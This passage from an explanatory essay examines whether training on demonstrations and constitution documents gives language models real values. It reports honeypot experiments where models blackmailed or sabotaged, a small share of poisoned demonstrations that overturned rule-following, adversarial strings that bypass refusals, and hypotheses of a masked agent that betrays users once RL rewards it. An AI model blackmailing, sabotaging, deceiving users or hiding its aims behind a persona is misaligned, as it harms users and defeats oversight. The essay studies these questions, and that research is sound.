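Training on the advice data matched training on the larger set of honeypots, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The model trained on the advice data also did better in a broader automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct, while training on the plain refusals had brought no improvement there. This improvement is stronger evidence of a value than refusing one more honeypot, because nobody had shown the model how to act when it had tools, a goal and a chance to cheat.

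The other kind of training can have narrow effects. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on synthetic honeypots, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

### Better reasons or better answers?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The instructions that made the responses discuss ethics could also have made them more careful, more transparent and better at finding legitimate alternatives. In one of the responses that gives reasons, the assistant plans to finish its urgent work, document the problem and object through proper channels, and a model could learn to do the same without learning why it is right.

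The plain refusals also included some reasons. In one, the assistant says that sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. So the comparison was between brief reasons and fuller ones, in responses that also differed in other ways.

The advice data raises the same difficulty. Before the final rewriting step, the assistant answered with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. Those answers presumably gave reasons too, as advice usually does, yet training on them left misbehaviour at 19%. In the final step, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better, which may have improved the reasons, the advice or both.

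Two other results from the same work show that misbehaviour can fall without any change in the reasons. In the first, the researchers inserted an instruction to be ruthless into the training prompts, before responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour further. A Bayesian account could explain this, because good behaviour is stronger evidence about a character who has just been told to be ruthless. In the second, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat prompts during reinforcement learning. The tools were of no use for the tasks, but the model improved faster on the honeypots. It may have been learning that its usual standards also apply when it has tools.

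A cleaner experiment would change the explanations but keep the decisions and practical suggestions the same. Researchers could delete the ethical reasoning from the successful transcripts, or replace it with equally polished reasoning from unrelated dilemmas, much as other researchers swapped the steps of mathematics solutions. If the model did as well with the unrelated reasoning, the benefit would have come from something else in the responses.

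### Reciting the reasons

A model can also learn to give reasons merely as part of its manner. It might write phrases such as "this would violate her privacy" whenever a prompt sounds like a dilemma, without those reasons affecting what it does.

Baines and colleagues found something close to this in a fictional world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and whose turn it is. The researchers trained a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one required under the charter. When following the charter later meant choosing a more expensive crew, the model did so 90% of the time, and kept doing so as that crew's price rose.

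Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation it still recited the rules correctly and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. The children who watched a hypocrite in Bryan and Walbek's experiment showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

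The documents in this experiment presented following the charter as the clerk's ultimate objective. They taught that objective more than the reasons for it, so a model given better reasons might have resisted the conflicting examples. The honeypot experiment partly tests this, because its spec did contain arguments. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the demonstrations there, Qwen2.5's misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, and reached 65% without them. When they reversed 20%, misbehaviour returned to its pre-training level of 67% even with the documents. The explanations gave some protection against bad examples, but not much against a large number of them.

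The conflict also works in the other direction. When documents about profit came first, replacing 2% of the assignments with ones that favoured the charter reduced the model's profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. A few informative examples can evidently outweigh a lot of description. As with the rival reward functions, the ambiguous assignments were consistent with both aims, so only the 164 conflicting ones gave the model evidence about which was right.

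Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes related problems with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained it on documents about Gemini's good traits, on conversations that showed the traits, or on both. Early versions trained on documents could list the traits but did not yet reliably show them in conversation. One set of demonstrations taught the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and it began asking even about "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they suggested that the model should always ask.

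The same team also tested whether a manner of speaking was affecting conduct. Many of their demonstrations opened by validating the user's feelings, and they worried that this encouraged the model to accept users' delusions. When they removed those demonstrations, such openings fell from 26% to 20% of responses, but the model was no less likely to endorse a delusion.

Their experiments also provide some outside support for Anthropic's approach. Training on conversations in which the assistant gave advice improved Gemini's behaviour on all four of their safety tests, including ones with tools and hostile users. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, though the team spent weeks getting that method to work. These results show that the effect isn't limited to Claude, but they don't separate the effect of reasons from that of quality, because the researchers used a similar rewriting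 step.

### Rules that nobody demonstrates

If a model understands the reasons for a set of rules, demonstrations of some of the rules should be enough for it to follow the rest. Baines and colleagues tested a version of this idea with documents that described all seven of the charter's clauses and demonstrations that covered only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been given the documents. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

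Some of the documents worked through cases in which a clerk applied the missing clauses. When the researchers replaced these with documents that described the clauses in general terms, the improvement shrank. Part of what the model learned from the documents therefore came from the examples. This complicates the contrast between documents and demonstrations, since a story about an honest AI also shows it acting honestly.

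In another experiment, the documents described an invented programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules, and the demonstrations used only four. GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four in 75% of test problems before the demonstrations and in 50% after 1,024 of them. Demonstrations that never use a rule may teach the model that it doesn't apply. A broad concern for honesty might extend to new cases more easily, since syntax is much more arbitrary than morality. A model can't work out from a language's purpose that lines should end in two semicolons. Still, a developer who demonstrates only some of the conduct in its spec can't assume that training on the documents will teach the rest.

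### Claude's values and the model's own

Even when a model absorbs the reasons, it may connect them with a particular character. In a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude. They suggest the model read the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how fictional AIs behave.

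They therefore tried to change what the model expects of AIs in general. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't written to resemble the honeypots. A much larger collection of documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Stories can include a character's private thoughts, so they can give reasons that would sound odd in a reply to a user. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation.

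The researchers also rewrote the documents as conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. The original documents taught the constitution's content better than the conversations did. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the conversations may learn that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about its values, instead of learning the information as fact.

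After this training, models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and expressed the constitution's values less fully when asked for their own views. The gap persisted when the researchers added demonstrations of good answers, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a student can know what a good doctor would do without having decided to be one. A model's answers about itself are weak evidence of what it will do, but this gap matters because the two questions differ only in whether they are about Claude's opinions or the model's own.

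Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which counts against the idea that they had only memorised it. But these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, so the correlation can't show that knowing the constitution caused them to blackmail less.

Anthropic did this work on its own models with its own tests, and outsiders can't repeat most of it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that Claude Opus 4.5's 0% rate on the honeypots doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in other situations. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

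### Whether the lesson lasts

A value also has to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with a smaller Claude model, and the versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning environments rewarded harmless behaviour, which would tend to reinforce what the documents had taught.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less durable effects after a different kind of training. The researchers trained models similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' scenarios about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. They then trained the models to reason about mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training. The two models still answered questions like those in the scenarios differently, but in more realistic tests with users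 or tools they behaved about the same on average.

These documents described invented AIs in invented situations, so the experiment didn't test whether a model remembers the reasons behind its own spec. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) come closer to testing this in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, where they used documents to teach a model particular values about animals. The model's advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. A developer who teaches the reasons early may therefore have to keep giving the model chances to act on them.

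## The objection that a model does not learn from a demonstrator as a child does

A developer who gives a model reasons, and then opportunities to act on them, is treating it somewhat like a pupil. Some critics think this comparison is mistaken. One objection is that children copy people because they want to, whereas a model copies without wanting anything. Another is that a model can learn to predict a kind person perfectly without becoming at all like that person. If either objection is right, the evidence about how children take on values from adults may not apply to supervised fine-tuning.

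### Copying without wanting to

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models copy by a mechanism that human brains don't have. When a model in pretraining observes that the next letter is "a", training makes it more likely to output "a" in that context, so the observation directly becomes behaviour. People use different signals for watching and acting. Someone watching a skateboarder predicts sights and sounds, but to ride a skateboard they must send commands to their own muscles, and there is no simple way to convert those predictions into commands.

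Byrnes thinks people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward signals in the brain. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he says that brains keep expectations separate from desires. A base model has no obvious counterpart to this separation, because it outputs whatever it predicts will come next.

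Byrnes is writing about pretraining, but SFT uses the same loss, so his point applies to demonstrations too. He attributes about 99% of a current model's competent behaviour to imitating people. To illustrate, he supposes that a model with random weights would write a correct proof of a difficult theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. With these mostly invented numbers, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement, about 95%.

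The difference matters to Byrnes because he thinks watching other people doesn't by itself change what we want. If you see a man queue and get ice cream, you learn that you can queue and that doing so gets you ice cream. You may join him if you like ice cream, but watching him didn't make you like it. Most people also have an innate drive to fit in, so they absorb some attitudes along with the facts. Someone without that drive would learn only the facts. Byrnes says that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others end up making them better at faking empathy.

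On this account, the children in Mischel and Liebert's bowling experiment could take on an adult's strict standard because they already wanted to do as others did. A model has no such drive, so the children's behaviour can't show that demonstrations will give a model values. Byrnes still thinks direct copying is the main reason today's models seem fairly nice, since copying human behaviour brings along the desires and habits that underlie it. He worries more about a future AI that learns by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do, but lacks people's social drives.

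He also expects the niceness of language models to weaken. He divides a base model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that turns into betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as grumpiness or incoherence. Rewarding nice answers removes most of the grumpiness and incoherence, but it can't separate the two kinds of niceness because they look the same in training. The ratio between them therefore stays roughly as it was in human writing, where kindness is usually sincere. Reinforcement learning for competence then favours whatever works, including lying and cheating.

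This account is only a sketch. The last step rests partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. OpenAI found that the effects of documents about good and bad AIs faded during later reasoning training. That fits the idea that imitated conduct can wear off, but it doesn't show that betrayal replaces it.

The contrast with people may also be too sharp, because people sometimes act the way they expect themselves to act. A woman who thinks of herself as bad with money may leave her bills unopened, then start opening them once she comes to see herself as careful. This is at least a little like a model producing what it predicts.

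### The actress in the bar

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that a model trained to imitate human behaviour also acquires human desires. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and she would stay sober even if she went on to play one of them. Someone who could adjust her brain to improve her predictions would avoid making her drunk, because she might then confuse one drinker with another. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, for the same reason, we shouldn't expect a network that predicts many different people to become like any of them.

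People often predict how an angry friend will act by imagining being angry themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this works because human brains are alike, and that a language model, which starts out unlike any human mind, can't use the same shortcut. They also point out that reasoning under uncertainty usually means keeping track of several possibilities rather than acting out one in detail.

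Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to what might seem the best case for teaching by demonstration, a model trained only on kind things people have said. The model might behave kindly and talk movingly about a shared future, and they admit that it might make them cry. But they write, "It wouldn't be real." In their view, the kindness would be a mask over something unknown and not very human. They think anyone who believes that the model has become like the character it plays needs to give an additional argument for it.

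Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person is harder than being one. A person who is asked for random words might say "mongo" without effort, but a mind that could give "mongo" a 20% chance beforehand would have to know a great deal about the speaker. Similarly, a web page might list the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but predicting the primes requires factoring the product. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a model trained to predict text thought the way people do.

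One commenter objected that the essay shows only what task the model trains on, not what kind of system the training produces. A network could predict things no person could and still contain something like a human character.

The actress is also a convenient example because being drunk would make her worse at her job, whereas being honest wouldn't obviously make anyone worse at predicting people. Once SFT begins, she stops predicting everyone in the bar and plays one part thousands of times, and someone adjusts her brain whenever she departs from the script. She doesn't need a separate self behind the part to do this, although the loss wouldn't necessarily remove one.

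Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned both with whether the model feels kindness and with what it will do. Having a value is a matter of conduct, so a mask of kindness that the model kept on in every situation, even when it would gain by dropping it, would count as a value even if the model felt nothing. The mask argument therefore has no bearing on whether demonstrations teach values unless something behind the mask sometimes controls what the model does.

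### The coffee lid and the plant pot

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who helped to model children as Bayesian learners, objects for a different reason. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that language models are best understood as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, that pass on what people have already worked out. Children do this too, but they also find things out by acting on the world and revising their beliefs when the results surprise them. Even their imitation seems to depend on their beliefs about the other person's goals and about cause and effect.

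The researchers tested this with household objects. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is the object most closely associated with the sleeve, but only the pot could replace it. The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the useful object 85.2% of the time, and the 30 adults chose it 95.7% of the time. When asked instead which object went best with the sleeve, the children chose the associated object 88.4% of the time and the adults 84.9%.

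Yiu and colleagues gave the same questions to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. The models were almost as good as people at choosing the object that went with the sleeve. They were much worse than people at solving the problem, and tended to choose the lid again.

Another set of experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right block, or in some cases the right combination of blocks, is on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Language models received the children's observations in words but struggled to work out the rule.

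These results are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, so the scores can't show how a current model would do, and the researchers put "(yet)" in the paper's subtitle. Training has also changed. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model some feedback on whether it is right, which it can't get by copying text. That feedback is still narrower than a child's experience with blocks and cups, and it doesn't cover whether a value is good.

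The coffee problem's design is still useful because it separates surface similarity from functional similarity. The same distinction matters for honesty. The novelist's swindling scene is like the coffee lid because it resembles the used-car demonstrations but involves no deception. The builder's letters are like the plant pot because they look nothing like the demonstrations but would deceive someone in the same way. A model that had only passed on what it read would be more likely to refuse the novelist and help the builder. Researchers could build many such sets of moral cases and compare current models with children of different ages.

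### More control than a parent has

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think the differences between a model and a child make it easier to teach values to a model. In *AI is easy to control*, which Byrnes's 2023 essay quotes at length and responds to, they argue that parents have only crude tools. Parents can offer role models, rewards and punishments, but they can't see or change what is happening in a child's brain, and children sometimes rebel by doing the opposite of what they are told. Most people still absorb their culture's values fairly well.

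A developer can inspect every number in a network and calculate how to change it to make a given response more likely. Developers also choose everything the model reads, and they can reset it and repeat a test as often as they like without it remembering the last attempt. Pope and Belrose also expect training to remove hidden bad intentions. They argue that if part of the network were planning a murder, the training algorithm would tend to reuse that part for something that improved performance.

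Byrnes replies that their argument mixes two explanations of why children turn out well. One is that parents and society shape them. The other, which he favours, is that evolution gave people drives to be sociable and to fit in. He says parents deserve about as much credit for producing kind adults as for producing adults with four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of child-rearing doesn't show how well a similar process would work on a learner without those drives, and better tools wouldn't necessarily make up for the missing drives.

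This reply may understate what upbringing does. The children who copied a hypocrite's selfishness presumably had much the same drives as those who copied a generous adult, yet they behaved differently. Drives may explain why children copy, but the adults around them determine some of what they copy. Byrnes also concedes that much of Pope and Belrose's optimism seems plausible for an AI trained in basically the same way as current models, though he finds the pessimistic arguments plausible too. His main complaint is that Pope and Belrose don't say their case may not apply to other kinds of AI.

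The more serious difficulty for Pope and Belrose is that developers can control what a model reads without knowing what it will learn. A fondness for cats passed from one model to another even through filtered lists of numbers. A developer could have read every conversation in WildChat and Alpaca without foreseeing how training on them would change a model's answers about immigration. The argument about hidden intentions has a similar weakness, because the training algorithm responds only to what affects the loss. It would tend to remove a plan that never changes the model's answers in training only if the network needed the space for something else.

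Still, the same control let researchers find these effects. They trained copies of one model on data that differed in a single respect, which no one could do with a child. A developer who notices that early training went wrong can also start again from an earlier copy of the model, whereas a parent can't return a 15-year-old to early childhood to teach a lesson differently.

### The creature and the operating system

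Even if SFT gives the Assistant good values, the trained model may not always act on them. Marks and colleagues, who developed the persona selection model, compare several accounts of what might lie behind the Assistant and leave open whether it is the only part of the system with aims.

On the most worrying view, the network is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. The monster has its own aims and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them, and it might take the mask off in an unfamiliar situation. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. The simulation doesn't use the Assistant for purposes of its own, just as the laws of physics don't use people.

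| Picture | What has aims | Is knowing the Assistant's character enough to predict behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Masked creature | The network, and its aims may be unlike any person's | No |
| Actor | A second humanlike character who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor never distorts the part |
| Router | The characters, and to a small extent a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not always |
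| Operating system | The Assistant | Yes, except when the network portrays it badly |

The router, which selects the character the model plays, is the least familiar of these. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. The developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so neither character lies, but the user still ends up with a false belief. Demonstrations could therefore make every character honest and still leave the developer with a product that deceives users.

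Some of the evidence favours the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers that show a conversation has begun. The model treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. If the model had plans of its own behind the Assistant character, we might expect signs of them when it isn't playing the Assistant, but the researchers usually see no more coherent aims there than in a base model.

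They also give a theoretical reason. Developers train for conduct that a person could show, so adapting one of the base model's existing characters should be easier for the training algorithm than building a new agent from nothing. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

Other results count against the idea that the network only predicts text. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message after the words "it came up", writing "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of this test, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave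 the two outcomes about even odds.

Similarly, when a document began with instructions for making anthrax, the model always changed the subject, even though there was no conversation and so no Assistant to refuse. Other researchers have found features in post-trained networks that have no counterpart in the base model, though in one study these were less than 1% of the features.

The coin result supports the idea of a masked creature less than it may seem to. It shows that something outside the Assistant's lines affects what the network writes, but the effect matches the Assistant's preferences. A creature with alien aims would have no obvious reason to prefer dice to poison. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own, at least in this case. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may instead have spread to everything the network writes.

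The best argument for taking seriously the idea that training could create an agent distinct from the characters a language model imitates comes from other kinds of networks. Networks that began with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without seeing any human games. They had no characters to draw on, so training must have created the agent that pursued victory. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could produce something similar in a language model. Byrnes has the same worry, although his argument starts from imitation in the brain. On both accounts, good demonstrations are more likely to determine a model's behaviour while most of its abilities still come from predicting people.

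### Different mechanisms, possibly the same values

Byrnes makes a good case that models and children learn from examples by different mechanisms, but that doesn't settle whether the dispositions they end up with generalise in the same way. Suppose one apprentice sews hidden seams carefully because he admires his master, and another does so because the master docks his pay for bad ones. While the master is in the workshop, nobody can tell the two apprentices apart. Knowing how they learned gives us a reason to check the seams they sew when the master is away, but we can't predict the result from that alone, because the second apprentice may have come to care about seams over the years.

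Byrnes's skateboarding example suggests a test for models. A child copies people it admires and not people it despises, while a model in SFT learns from both. The inoculation experiments come close to this test, since the models learned an evil assistant's behaviour but mostly didn't show it under ordinary prompts. A child who watches a villain may similarly learn what the villain does without making a habit of it, though the models didn't need to dislike the evil assistant.

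Other results have no clear parallel in children. Researchers have found meaningless strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests when a user adds them to the prompt. Marks and colleagues think these strings disrupt the network's portrayal of the Assistant without changing the Assistant's character, as a story might suffer if its author got drunk. They may be right, but someone relying on the Assistant to refuse is no safer if the failure is in the network rather than the character.

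To help decide between these views, researchers could test Byrnes's prediction by giving copies of one model the same demonstrations, followed by different amounts of reinforcement learning for competence. If he is right, the copies with more of this training should betray users more often when betrayal is advantageous, even if developers have fixed the errors that let models succeed by cheating. If betrayal stayed rare, imitated kindness would be more robust than he expects. Pope and Belrose's view implies that developers should usually be able to predict what a model will learn from new demonstrations, including conduct the demonstrations don't show.

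Evidence for a masked creature would be behavior that serves the same aim in settings with little else in common, including text outside any conversation. No character in the training text could plausibly have that aim, so ordinary lying or cheating wouldn't be enough, since many human characters do both. The operating system picture would gain support if researchers could reliably predict from the Assistant's character how it would behave in unfamiliar situations, especially when it could gain by behaving differently.

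Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is harder to test because a model that perfectly imitated kindness would behave just like a kind one. Good conduct alone therefore can't refute the claim, and some of the evidence would have to come from inside the network. Researchers can already push a model's activations away from the Assistant persona, and the model then seems to stop identifying as an AI assistant. This doesn't expose a hidden agent with its own plans, but a model that can play one character could presumably play others.
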